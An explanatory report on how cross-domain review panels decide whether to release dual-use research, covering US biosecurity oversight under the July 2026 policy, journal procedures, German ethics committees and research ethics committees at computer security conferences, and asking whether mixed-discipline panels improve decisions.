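# Cross-domain review panels before research is released: who sits on them and whether they improve decisions

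## What a pre-release review panel is asked to decide

Before a piece of research goes public, a pre-release review panel considers what other people might do with it and advises or decides how much to release. Biologists, computer-security conferences and AI companies use such panels. Some are permanent, and others meet once to review a single paper. Many include members from outside the field, on the theory that researchers can know a method thoroughly and still have little idea who would want to misuse it.

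A paper published in *Science* in October 2025 shows the sort of choice involved. A team that included Microsoft researchers had finished a manuscript on AI and biosecurity, with data and methods that could help people guard against biological attacks but that someone planning an attack might also want. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* recounts that some people urged full transparency, so that others could reproduce the work and build on it, while others urged restraint. The paper was published, but the sensitive data and methods were placed under tiered access. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, helps run the access system, and how much to share is decided person by person, according to the MIT student newspaper The Tech (2025).

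### The options

Release means making a research output available outside the group that produced it. The output can be a paper, a dataset, code, an AI model's trained weights or the details of a software flaw, and a panel can review each separately.

*Full release* means publishing everything. *Redaction* means publishing the results without the parts that would help a misuser most, usually methods or data. *Delay* means holding work back for a period, ideally while somebody builds a defence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) includes a version in which researchers immediately announce that the work exists and why they are holding it, and put a time lock on the rest. *Staged release* means releasing an output in steps, with time between them to watch for harm; *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) gives OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 as the standard example.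 *Managed access*, the choice in the Microsoft case, means giving material only to applicants who have passed a check. The last option is *no release*.

Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, written for a biosecurity centre at the research organisation RAND, tie several of these options to a risk score. At intermediate risk, researchers would publish without the hazardous details. At high risk, they would share results only with people who need them. At critical risk, they would not do the research, but this advice is of little use once a manuscript is finished.

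In practice there have often been fewer options. Under a 1985 US presidential directive, fundamental research was either open or classified, as *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* explained in 2018. Redaction was not an option unless the government invoked export controls. Journal editors who received worrying virus papers almost always published them in full, usually after asking for more detail on safety precautions.

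It is also unclear how much withholding achieves. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, describe mock panels that met soon after OpenAI held back GPT-2's weights. Participants played reviewers at an imaginary technology company and had to decide whether to publish an AI advance with its code, training data and trained model. They repeatedly raised the possibility that other laboratories were close behind, in which case refusing to publish might delay access to the advance by a few months or years. The value of the delay would then depend on what defenders did with the time. The organisers then surveyed 20 AI researchers, a sample they call unscientific. One group thought openness was best in almost all cases, another thought review before publication might be useful, and a third preferred sharing within trusted circles.

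### Harm during a study and harm after it

The panel considers *downstream effects*, meaning the consequences of other people using the released output. Suppose a laboratory alters a virus. If a technician catches it, the harm occurred during the research, and better equipment or training might have prevented it. If the laboratory publishes its method and a stranger follows it two years later, any resulting harm is a downstream effect, which could occur however careful the laboratory was.

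Committees that deal with harm like the technician's are well established. Institutional biosafety committees review laboratory work with modified organisms, and institutional review boards (IRBs) protect people who take part in studies. The required membership of an IRB resembles the mixed panel one would want for judging downstream effects. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), it must have at least five members of varying backgrounds, including a scientist, someone whose main concerns lie outside science and someone with no tie to the institution. An IRB can refuse a study, but under the same rules it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The Justice Department's version of the rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, still contained that sentence in July 2026.

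The board's test is therefore lopsided. It weighs the risks to participants against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study should produce, but it ignores the harm somebody might do with that knowledge. The only example in the text is effects on public policy, which hints at a reason for the limit. Few researchers would want a local committee to veto a study because its findings might change a law. Still, the gap is large. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe a Stanford panel that reviews risks to society before grant money is released. They point out that many boards decline to review AI research that involves no human subjects.

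Peer review does not fill the gap either. According to the 2025 editorial *From novice to expert*, journals typically ask reviewers whether the investigators tackled their question rigorously, whether the design is sound and whether the discussion over-reaches the data. None of these questions is about misuse, and a reviewer doing the job properly will ask for more detail, which can make misuse easier. The Tech reports that *Science* turned down the first version of the Microsoft paper because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Microsoft's Eric Horvitz was not surprised, since the team had wanted to prevent bad actors from replicating it.

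Some journals have a separate procedure for "dual-use" manuscripts, meaning ones that people could use for harm as well as good. David Resnik and colleagues at a US health institute surveyed 400 life-science journals, and only 7.7% (about twelve) of the 155 that replied had a written policy, according to the 2012 article *One Study, Two Paths*. One editor had handled such manuscripts without having heard the term. The survey is old and most journals did not answer it, but *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* reported in 2021 that journals with written policies were still a minority.

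### Why mix disciplines, and why not

An ordinary peer reviewer is a *single-domain reviewer*, someone with the same training as the authors. A *cross-domain panel* has members from at least two disciplines, including at least one outside the field of the work.

The first argument for drawing panel members from several fields is that researchers may not know enough to assess how their own work could be misused. Atanda and colleagues would have the research team answer questions partway through a project about whether anyone could prevent misuse of the results, detect it early or trace it to a culprit. They concede that the team may lack the expertise to answer, and they accept "I don't know". That seems realistic, since a virologist has no particular reason to know how investigators trace an attack, though somebody from law enforcement might. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of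 Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) found that most life scientists have little awareness of biosecurity issues. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014) adds that researchers have a conflict of interest when they judge their own work, and cites a University of Maryland proposal for independent reviewers with both scientific and security expertise. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence* (2026) called on publishers to set up interdisciplinary committees for manuscripts of concern.

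This reasoning makes the idea plausible but is not evidence that it works, and even in theory the benefit is limited. A review board decides based on what its members already know, as *Beyond Research Ethics* observed of IRBs in 2019. Adding another discipline expands that knowledge, but some consequences are unknown to everyone.

The argument against including outsiders is that they may misjudge the technique. They might think a step is easy when it takes years of bench skill, or be alarmed by a result that has been in textbooks for a decade. The result is a *false alarm*, meaning harmless work marked as hazardous. When real hazards are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them. As an invented example, suppose that 1 manuscript in 100 is hazardous and that a panel wrongly flags 1 in 10 of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 manuscripts, the panel would raise about 99 false alarms and catch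 at most 10 real hazards.

Each review takes time, and a panel that wrongly holds a paper back can do damage because, as the National Academies stress, open publication can alert people to a risk and give them the basis for a countermeasure. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025) reports that some researchers argue US policy on *dual-use research of concern* misses worrying work, discourages valuable work and takes too long. The term, which was the policy's central category from 2012 until July 2026, refers to life-science research that people could readily misapply to cause serious harm. These complaints are about oversight in general rather than cross-domain panels, and a panel made up entirely of biologists could be just as slow.

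Including more kinds of experts on a panel may just lead to more disagreement. The National Academies found that experts hold "fundamentally divergent views" about the nature of the biosecurity threat. A mixed panel could have the same dispute and be unable to settle it.

### Noticing a hazard and deciding better

A mixed panel may notice hazards that single-domain reviewers miss, and noticing them may lead to better decisions about release. These two claims are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence.

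A panel could be good at spotting hazards and still decide badly. It might find a hazard but have no lawful option between full publication and secrecy. It might withhold information that defenders needed because of a real but minor hazard. Or the hazard might be serious, but the decision might make no difference because attackers already had the information.

It is easier to study whether a panel notices hazards than whether it makes better decisions. A researcher can give the same manuscripts, some with known hazards, to mixed and unmixed groups and count the hazards each group catches and its false alarms. Decisions can't be tested so simply, partly because serious misuse is rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 released works leads to serious harm under ordinary review, and that a mixed panel would halve that rate. Detecting the difference reliably (at the usual 5% significance level and 80%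 power) would require following roughly 47,000 works under each kind of review. The National Academies described the number of cases that had ever received detailed biosecurity review as small.

Rare harms are also hard for a panel to score. Atanda and colleagues warn that a scoring grid like theirs can put a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same box, which hides a hundredfold difference in expected harm.

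It is also hard to judge a panel's decision afterwards, because nobody sees what would have happened under the other choice. If a panel withholds a method and no attack follows, the panel may have prevented one, but it may also be that nobody was going to try, or that anyone who wanted the method could have got it elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* takes two factors from earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe that affect whether publication favours attackers or defenders: how likely attackers are to learn the same thing another way, and how well defenders can use the information to protect themselves. The panel has to guess at both when it decides, and if the work stays unpublished, they largely remain guesses. Releasing the work reveals only a little more, since misuse can come years later or be impossible to trace to the paper.

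Outsiders rarely see a panel's reasoning because much of it is kept secret. The United States Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires a new federal review body to publish a yearly account of its recommendations, leaving out anything that might compromise national security or confidential business information. Local reviewers may have to sign non-disclosure agreements. There are decent reasons for this secrecy, since a full explanation of why a paper is dangerous can help someone cause the harm. But the quality of decisions is difficult to assess even for IRBs (*Institutional Review Board Assessment*, 2020), which have a far larger caseload and much less reason for secrecy.

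### When the panel meets

Review can come before funding, during the work or at publication. The July 2026 US policy covers all three stages, but it sets requirements only for the first two and makes a suggestion for the third. Before funding, researchers must attest in writing whether their proposal could involve dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more harmful in specified ways. If it could, and an agency is considering it for funding, the proposal goes to the federal review body, which should answer within 90 days where practicable. During the work, researchers whose project may have crossed into the prohibited category must halt it and notify the funder within 24 hours. At publication, journal editors "could consider" a stricter review than ordinary peer review.

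Most people who have looked at timing favour early review. The National Academies judged early intervention "more appropriate and likely to be more effective" than intervention at publication, and many participants in the mock AI panels found that consequences are easier to shape at the design stage. The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme also reviewed ethics at the funding stage. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, applicants filled in a checklist, and two or more outside experts carried out any full screening that followed.

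Early review takes place before there are any results. Atanda and colleagues therefore schedule a second assessment within eight weeks of a project's start, because the nature of a hazard can be hard to determine until the work is well under way. They schedule a final assessment before publication. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* reports that in practice many concerns become apparent only when researchers write up their findings.

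At every stage, someone first has to select the work and send it to the panel. This step, *referral*, often falls to the authors. In the RAND scheme, a lead researcher who answers "no" to the opening question about hazards skips the remaining questions, and if management agrees, the review ends. This is a problem for a mixed panel, because a hazard the author cannot see may never reach the people who could see it. As a partial remedy, the United States Government's review body may audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year.

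A panel that reviews a finished manuscript can still change what the researchers disclose, when and to whom, but not what they made. By then, the laboratory has made the virus or trained the model, and its members know how to do it again. They may also have presented the results at a conference or posted a preprint, which makes the paper public before any journal reviewer has read it. *The Story behind the Science* (2026) recounts that the preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv turn away papers that might jeopardise public health measures, but this screening also happens after the work is done.

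## How biology makes up its review panels

Five kinds of reviewer can assess a US biology project before its results are public: the investigator, one or more committees at the institution, the funding agency, a federal review body and a journal. The first four mostly judge a plan for experiments, and only the journal is sure to see a finished paper. Federal rules require the widest mix of disciplines on the federal review body, which advises on funding, but no particular mix at the journal, where editors decide whether to publish.

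### The rules and what they cover

The first US policy on dual-use research of concern, issued in March 2012, had funding agencies look for such research among their own projects. A second policy, in 2014, covered the same research (Federal Register, 2014) but added review at the institutions that received the funding. A 2024 policy was meant to merge the two and also cover pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, roughly those that people have altered to spread more easily or cause worse disease. COGR, an association of research institutions, wrote that the 2024 policy "vastly expands" the number of agents and experiments needing review.

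Universities prepared for the 2024 policy to take effect on 6 May 2025. That month an executive order changed the plan, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, withdrew its instructions for carrying out the policy. By 9 May no other agency had told institutions how it would apply the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

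The replacement bears the date 20 July 2026, and NIH announced it to researchers on 28 July. Earlier policies worked from lists of agents. The United States Government's new policy applies to any microbe, virus or biological toxin, and it bars federal money for *dangerous gain-of-function research*. That means work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

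- making the agent's effects more harmful (this includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules)
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resist useful treatments or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible
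- re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The work must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". If a project could potentially lead to one of the outcomes and to such consequences, it counts as *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research, and an agency may fund it after federal review. The reviewers must make sure the project stays out of the prohibited category.

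The definition of those consequences includes information hazards, meaning harm caused by the spread of knowledge. Reviewers can therefore consider downstream effects, which institutional review boards are supposed to leave out under federal rules. But the policy does not prohibit purely computational work, even the design of a new biological agent, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a restricted list. The policy would cover a proposal to make the designed agent in a laboratory. The White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in software and models.

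### The investigator

Before applying for federal money, the lead investigator has to decide whether the project falls into either category. Under the policy, the investigator should consider risks that are "biological, physical, technological, informational, epistemic, etc.", a wider range than one microbiologist can easily assess.

The test for "potential" also relies on the investigator's own field. An outcome counts if scientists with relevant expertise would generally expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood", rather than think it technically possible but highly unlikely. This suits questions such as whether a mutation will help a virus spread, but the investigator also has to judge the effects on farming, the economy or national security.

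An official at the institution must certify each application, so a second person reviews the investigator's answer. A researcher or institution that fails to recognise and report unanticipated dangerous research can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years.

### Institutional biosafety committees

The institutional biosafety committee is the oldest of these panels. It grew out of guidelines from nearly 50 years ago on recombinant DNA (genetic material scientists combine in the laboratory). NIH's current guidelines require the institution to select at least five members, who together must be able to understand the technology and assess its safety. At least two must have no other tie to the institution and must represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. A local public health official or someone active in environmental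 causes would qualify.

Other seats depend on the kind of work. Certain experiments on plants or animals require a specialist in containing those organisms. A laboratory working at the two highest biosafety levels, or growing modified organisms in batches of more than ten litres, needs a biological safety officer on the committee. The guidelines also recommend a member from the laboratory's technical staff, and members or consultants who know the law, professional standards and community attitudes. Nobody may review a project they are taking part in or have a direct financial interest in.

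The minutes of an April 2026 meeting at NIH's main campus list ten members present: three clinicians, three specialists in recombinant and molecular techniques (one of them also a virologist), an animal research expert, a biosafety officer and two unaffiliated members (NIH, 2026). The minutes identify nobody present as an expert in security, law enforcement or ethics.

Investigators register their projects with the committee. Many experiments that modify pathogens cannot begin until the committee approves them, while some low-risk experiments can begin as soon as the investigator files the registration. The committee can set containment levels, examine facilities and training, and review the work again later. The specific checks in the guidelines concern harm that might happen during the research, such as a leak or an infected technician. The committee's membership resembles that of a cross-domain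 panel, but its listed duties do not include considering what strangers might do with the published method.

On 19 August 2026, NIH proposed a biosafety policy that would strengthen these committees without changing that focus much. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the draft would extend oversight from recombinant and synthetic genetic material to biohazards generally, including unmodified microbes that cause human disease. It would also cover research that NIH does not fund, if the institution receives any NIH money, but it would no longer cover modified plants. The draft keeps the requirement for two unaffiliated members, according to *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy* (2026), a summary by the CITI Program, a research-training provider.

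The public would be able to monitor the committees more easily. According to a comparison table from NIH (2026), institutions would keep current membership lists on their websites, whereas they now file a list with NIH each year. They would also have to post incident reports publicly. Under NIH's draft template for minutes (2026), institutions could not remove members' names, but the minutes would not have to record who said what. The template also recommends that at least one unaffiliated member be present for a meeting to do business.

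Another change could reduce the outsiders' role. Today the full committee must review every project that needs its approval. Under the draft, one member or a small group could approve specified classes of lower-risk work on its behalf. That would save time on routine projects, but community members might see some of them only in a list of approvals. Whether this matters depends on how well the institution sorts the projects, since someone has to recognise an unusual hazard to send the work to the full committee.

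Comments on the draft closed on 19 October. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) scheduled the final policy for the fall of 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after final publication.

### The institution's review entity

A separate panel, the *institutional review entity*, handles research that might meet the July 2026 policy's definition of dangerous. The policy requires the panel to have at least five members with expertise in the life sciences and enough knowledge to review such work. It encourages institutions to add people from the local community and the biosafety committee, but does not require either. It also does not require anyone from security, law enforcement, ethics or the social sciences.

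Five virologists could therefore satisfy the rule. They would be qualified to judge whether an experiment will work, but on a virology project they would all be single-domain reviewers. An institution can choose to set up a cross-domain panel, but the rule doesn't require one.

At least one university had already chosen a narrower membership under the earlier rules. UNT Health's *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (2026), approved that January, makes the review entity a subset of the biosafety committee and leaves out the community members. UNT Health may change the charter now that there is a new policy, but it would not have to under the new wording, provided that five of the remaining members have the right expertise.

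The policy isn't entirely clear about which institutions need a review entity. One part requires it where an institution proposes or supports research with gain-of-function potential, while another requires it at every institution that receives federal life-science money. FASEB's *Washington Update*, from a federation of biological societies, adopts the broader reading, which would require a college with one federal grant for studying plant growth to find five suitable reviewers.

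The review entity starts work when an investigator thinks a project may qualify. Together they write an initial analysis of risks and benefits before the application is submitted. If the agency is considering funding the project, the investigator and review entity write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The plan must change the experiments so that no prohibited research takes place, and it can add measures such as restricted laboratory access or cybersecurity. If the project goes ahead, the review entity checks the plan at least once a year. It can revise the plan, but the funding agency must approve the changes.

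The review entity both helps the investigator write the assessment and oversees the result. This is practical because the investigator knows the experiment best, but it means the federal reviewers start from a document that the applicant helped to write.

A project may need review by both local panels, the biosafety committee for containment and the dual-use entity for dual-use concerns. In November 2025, a biosafety committee at NIH's Rocky Mountain Laboratories approved a project by ten votes to none, subject to minor changes and review by the dual-use entity (NIH, 2025).

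NIH also has a committee that examines dual-use questions in research by its own scientists and adds specialists for particular cases. When it reviews a manuscript, it writes a statement for the journal but does not recommend for or against publication, leaving that decision to the editors.

### The funding agency and the federal review body

Agency staff check the investigator's answer for every life-science proposal they are considering funding, and must identify potentially dangerous research that the institution missed. The policy does not specify which disciplines these staff should come from. The staff pass the relevant projects to the *independent third-party review body*, a single panel for the whole federal government.

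This panel has to be a mixed one. The policy lists these fields for its officials and outside experts:

- molecular biology, microbiology and clinical medicine
- biosafety, biosecurity, biodefence and cybersecurity
- the development and supply of medical countermeasures for people and animals
- law enforcement and national security
- ethics and public health policy
- preparedness for public health and agricultural emergencies
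- the regulations on select agents, the dangerous pathogens and toxins that the government controls most closely.

The members can add other fields of expertise. Federal funding agencies set up the panel, which must publish its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. Intelligence, defence and law enforcement agencies must also have a chance to contribute information. Their information could help answer questions that a university panel cannot, such as whether a known group is looking for a particular method.

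The panel reads the institution's assessment and plan and can ask for more information. It then makes a "final recommendation" to the funding agency, which makes the award. The recommendation is advisory, and the policy does not specify what happens if the agency disagrees. An emergency or a critical national security need can justify a faster review, which should take no more than 30 days.

Congress has considered giving such a panel more power. GAO, Congress's auditor, describes two bills from March 2025 for an independent board that would review federal funding of high-risk life-science research. Agencies would need the board's approval to fund such research.

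The July policy set deadlines that run to January 2027:

| Task | Time allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies establish the federal review body | 90 days | 18 October 2026 |
| Agencies issue guidance to institutions | 120 days | 17 November 2026 |
| Institutions establish review entities | 180 days | 16 January 2027 |

The first two dates have passed. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Federal policy updates for life sciences researchers* (2026) tells staff that the third date is 17 January, one day later than a count from 20 July gives. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that NIH had already paused as potentially dangerous stay paused until both the guidance and the review mechanisms are in place.

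### NSABB

The better-known federal panel is the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which the government created in 2004. Its charter allows up to 25 voting members, whom the health secretary appoints. Their fields can include microbiology, infectious disease, plant health, law, national security, law enforcement and scientific publishing. Federal agencies also send nonvoting members.

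NSABB can advise on policy and, when the government asks, on particular research, as it did with the bird flu papers of 2011. It cannot stop an experiment, withdraw a grant or order a journal to cut a method, so its influence depends on whether officials, authors and editors accept its advice.

The July 2026 policy does not mention NSABB. Its list of fields for the new review body is about as broad as NSABB's, but it adds cybersecurity and leaves out scientific publishing. The omission makes sense for a panel that reviews funding proposals, but it means the policy does not require any member to know how a paper gets published or how much of a method an editor could remove while leaving a usable article.

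### Objections to the new policy and the government's case for it

Some of the criticism comes from people who want strict oversight. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of high-risk pathogen research, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, goes further and thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. Both views appear in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), which the Chinese news site Huxiu republished from another outlet. The article also reports that scientists complain the wording on risks and benefits is too broad for researchers to know in advance whether an experiment would break the rules.

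The projects that agencies paused in 2025 give these worries some support, because they show that a broad definition can produce what many specialists would consider false alarms. Huxiu reports that agencies paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Agencies also paused some antibody research with no direct link to a pathogen. These pauses came from the 2025 executive order, before the new policy existed, so they do not show how the new panels will decide.

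The United States Government argues that the policy replaces several complex and subjective policies with "a single, clear standard". It expects the federal review body to evaluate rigorously and impartially and to help restore public trust. It also says it does not intend to impede basic or applied research or its publication. The policy allows work on medical countermeasures.

The claim of clarity is only partly convincing. The seven outcomes are fairly specific, but reviewers must judge whether an experiment "could result in" serious social harm. They are also told, in a footnote, to weigh that harm against the potential benefit for countermeasures, so two competent panels could disagree. Guidance with worked examples would help, especially for institutions that rarely see such projects.

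A single federal panel can compare projects across agencies. If each agency ran its own panel, similar proposals might get different answers, and few agencies would see enough cases to learn much from them. But a single panel can also repeat the same mistake across agencies, and researchers who think it misunderstood their work have no other federal panel to turn to.

### What still covers publication

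The new policy applies mostly before a paper exists, but it can still affect release through the plan an investigator accepts in return for funding. That plan can include telling journal publishers about the research before submitting a manuscript, along with other controls on sharing information. The investigator has to follow these measures if the agency makes them conditions of the award.

The policy also lets journals choose whether to advise authors to identify covered research in their cover letters. If a journal does so, the authors must describe the precautions they took, any measures the funder required to limit information risks, and what the institution's review entity has done. A journal could therefore improve its referral of risky papers by adding a line to its instructions for authors.

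These provisions leave gaps. The policy strongly encourages institutions without federal funding to carry out equivalent oversight but does not require it. It also does not cover foreign authors who have no US grant. Some federally funded projects will look harmless as proposals but later produce a worrying result. The investigator should then halt the work and report it, but the policy does not create a federal panel to decide what the paper may contain.

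### How journals find reviewers

Editors have mostly handled this problem through their own procedures. In 2003 a group that included the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* issued a statement on publication and security. They agreed that an editor may sometimes find that a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefits, in which case the authors should change it or the journal should not publish it. The statement left each journal to decide who would advise the editor.

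Biology journals usually assemble review panels ad hoc. An editor or peer reviewer notices a possible problem and tells a senior editor, who looks for advisers who know biosecurity. The Nature journals have made this process more formal, with a monitoring group of senior editors that keeps a network of such advisers. The editors choose the advisers and decide what to do with their advice.

This lets a journal match its reviewers to the paper. A manuscript about a plant toxin might need a toxicologist and an expert in agricultural security, while one about a respiratory virus would need different people. A permanent committee could not easily include everyone it might need. But the outside experts see only what the editor refers to them, and the editor and ordinary reviewers usually come from the paper's own field.

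The editor's power is limited too. A journal can reject a paper or require the authors to remove a method before publication, but it cannot stop them from sending the full version to another journal or posting it online.

### Germany's local committees

Germany relies more on local advice and less on funding rules. In 2014 the German Research Foundation, the country's main research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, recommended that research institutions set up committees on the ethics of security-relevant research. A joint committee of the two organisations supports the local ones.

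These committees deal with security-relevant research in any field. A university can use the same committee for a virology project, a study of surveillance software and research on explosives. Institutions choose the members, generally from several disciplines, and the committee can consult outside specialists. Researchers worried about misuse can ask the committee for advice before starting a project or publishing its results.

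The committees' opinions are generally advisory. Researchers might find it easier to ask colleagues for advice than to report themselves to an official who could stop their funding. But this approach relies on researchers to notice the problem and be willing to follow the advice. In 2014 the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, proposed a law requiring scientists to consult a national commission before starting the most worrying biological research, but parliament did not enact it.

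A German committee covers more fields than a US review entity with only the required life scientists, so it may already include a computer scientist or lawyer when a biology project arrives. But members from other faculties will not necessarily know how people misuse pathogens, and a small university may have no biosecurity specialist. The committee would then need to recognise what it lacked and find an outside expert.

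## How computer security makes up its review panels

Computer security researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, and many of their papers explain how to break something that people still use. The larger conferences have research ethics committees that advise on such papers. The US government also has a board of officials that decides whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw in its product or keep the flaw secret for spying and other operations.

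The four leading conferences are USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). At each, a programme committee of researchers reviews submissions, and the programme chairs make the final decisions.

### One submission, from flag to decision

Suppose a team works out how to open a popular smart lock from the street and submits a paper about it. The example is invented, but the steps that follow are the ones committee chairs described in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski et al., 2026). A reviewer notices that the team never mentions telling the manufacturer and flags the paper on the review form. One or two members of the research ethics committee then read the paper and question the team through the submission website.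 The team replies that it told the manufacturer months ago and that a fix will go out before the conference. The ethics committee makes a recommendation, and the programme chairs decide.

The conference, not the committee, has the formal power to reject a paper. Most of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed wanted it to do so only as a last resort, after the authors had a chance to respond. If the lock team had forgotten to contact the manufacturer, it could still do so before publication, but it could not undo having mistreated people in an experiment. Telling whoever can fix a flaw, and allowing time for a fix before publishing, is called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. Some interviewees wanted exceptions to it, for instance for hardware makers whose products take years to change.

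Chairs can also accept a paper and attach a public statement about its ethics, as one conference did in 2015 with Encore, a study of internet censorship. Some interviewees liked the openness, but others thought it set a bad precedent. Readers may never see the statement, because authors often post preprints without it.

These ethics committees consider both harm from doing a study and harm from publishing it, and the interviewees counted both. A conference could therefore have a busy ethics committee that spends little time on what other people might do with a paper.

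### From the Menlo Report to permanent committees

In the 2000s a programme committee could still meet in one room and discuss every submission. Ethical questions came up informally, often over studies of leaked personal data or botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Workshops around 2010 led to the Menlo Report of 2012, which set out ethical principles for research on information and communication technology. It took respect for persons, beneficence and justice from an earlier US report on human-subjects research and added respect for law and the public interest.

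Security conferences were slow to mention the Menlo Report in their calls for papers. Hantke and colleagues reviewed 99 calls from conferences held between 1998 and 2025, and 12 messages from USENIX Security chairs. USENIX Security first mentioned research ethics in its 2013 call, in one sentence. NDSS followed in 2015, and IEEE S&P and CCS in 2017. None of the calls mentioned the Menlo Report before IEEE S&P's in 2022. Interviewees found the report hard to act on and too focused on the problems of its time. It is now archived, though security researchers still cite it.

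IEEE S&P and USENIX Security started the first research ethics committees in 2022. Nine interviewees brought up a paper that IEEE S&P had accepted in 2021, for which researchers had sent deliberately flawed code to the Linux kernel project without permission. One senior interviewee thought the paper only sped up a change that was already coming. The growth in submissions also mattered, since they have more than doubled since 2020 and no committee can now discuss them all in a meeting.

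The first USENIX group was semi-formal. The programme chairs asked 15 experienced programme committee members from different research fields to handle the papers that reviewers had flagged. A cryptographer and a network measurement specialist can correct each other, but both are security researchers, so the group was not yet a cross-domain panel.

NDSS has since set up a committee too. At CCS, the chairs of the subject tracks handle ethical questions within their own areas of expertise, and as of early 2026 there was no sign of a central committee. A track chair is likely to understand a paper's method well, but also to share the authors' blind spots. Ordinary reviewing may offset this a little. Under the 2026 ACM CCS *Call for Papers*, anyone on the programme committee may have to review any paper, so the first person to spot a problem could come from another part of the field.

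USENIX Security required the most from authors. In 2025 it became the first of the four conferences to require an ethics section in every paper. Many authors were unprepared for the rule, and the conference rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because they lacked the section. For 2026, it moved the ethics discussion to a separate appendix and kept the penalty for omitting it, which is rejection without review (USENIX, 2025).

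The 2026 rules also require a stakeholder analysis, according to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025). Authors have to work out who their research affects, how it affects them, what could reduce the harm and whether to go ahead. For the smart lock, the list might include the manufacturer, the lock's owners, their landlords and anyone hiding from a violent former partner. The analysis provides some of the benefit of a mixed panel with little effort, since it makes authors consider people outside their field, but it depends on them knowing enough to list the right people.

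### Who sits on the committees

Chairs have recruited members informally, choosing people they know have worked on the ethics of earlier papers. Some interviewees wanted members with more varied backgrounds and more members from outside the usual regions.

The clearest example of a cross-domain panel at a security conference comes from USENIX Security, which in 2025 added philosophers to its committee and paired them with technical members to review papers. Pairing addresses outside reviewers' lack of technical knowledge, because the philosopher can ask the technical member whether an attack is as easy as it looks. Two interviewees described the arrangement to Hantke and colleagues, who write that it reportedly worked well in bridging gaps in knowledge and communication.

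The interviews took place between April 2025 and January 2026. Ten of the 20 people interviewed were senior researchers, most of whom had chaired a programme or ethics committee. The other ten were junior researchers, mostly doctoral students. The interviewers asked them to rate several possible changes from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Proposed change | Average rating |
|---|---|
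| Outside ethics experts on the committees | 4.60 |
| Teaching material for particular research methods | 4.60 |
| Pairing new committee members with experienced ones | 4.25 |
| Ethics training for reviewers | 4.10 |
| One committee for all four conferences | 4.00 |
| A written summary of the ethics discussion for authors | 3.90 |
| A badge for papers with thorough ethical reflection | 2.45 |

The idea of including outside experts was tied for first place. If all 20 people answered, at least 12 must have given it the top mark. One senior interviewee expected a big gain for little extra work. The doubters thought outsiders would use different terms and lack technical knowledge, and that coordinating with them would take time. These worries are similar to those about outsiders in biology and do not seem to have put off many interviewees.

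But the ratings come from a small and unusual group. People who care about ethics were probably more likely to agree to an interview, and interviewees may have wanted to sound ethical. The junior researchers had all published at one of the four conferences, so the study missed anyone the conferences had kept out on ethical grounds. It also left out people in mid-career, who do much of the reviewing. The interviewers told everyone to ignore feasibility, so the ratings don't reflect the main practical objection to outside experts. Hantke and colleagues therefore warn against treating the ratings as a poll of security researchers. The small differences in the table also mean little, since the gap between 4.60 and 4.25 is a total of seven points across 20 people.

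Even a much larger survey would only show that researchers like the idea. It would not show whether outside experts notice hazards that security researchers miss, and the interviews contain almost nothing about that.

The kind of outsider also matters. Interviewees suggested philosophers, sociologists and lawyers, who could help a committee reason about consent, fairness or legal risk. A police investigator or someone who works at a women's refuge might be more useful for judging what burglars or stalkers would do with the smart lock paper.

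### Papers that nobody flags

An ethics committee normally sees only the papers that reviewers send it. Several interviewees worried that technically minded reviewers overlook ethical problems, in which case even a well-chosen committee would not see them. One suggested that the committee also check a random sample of papers, and Hantke and colleagues recommend this when it can't check every paper.

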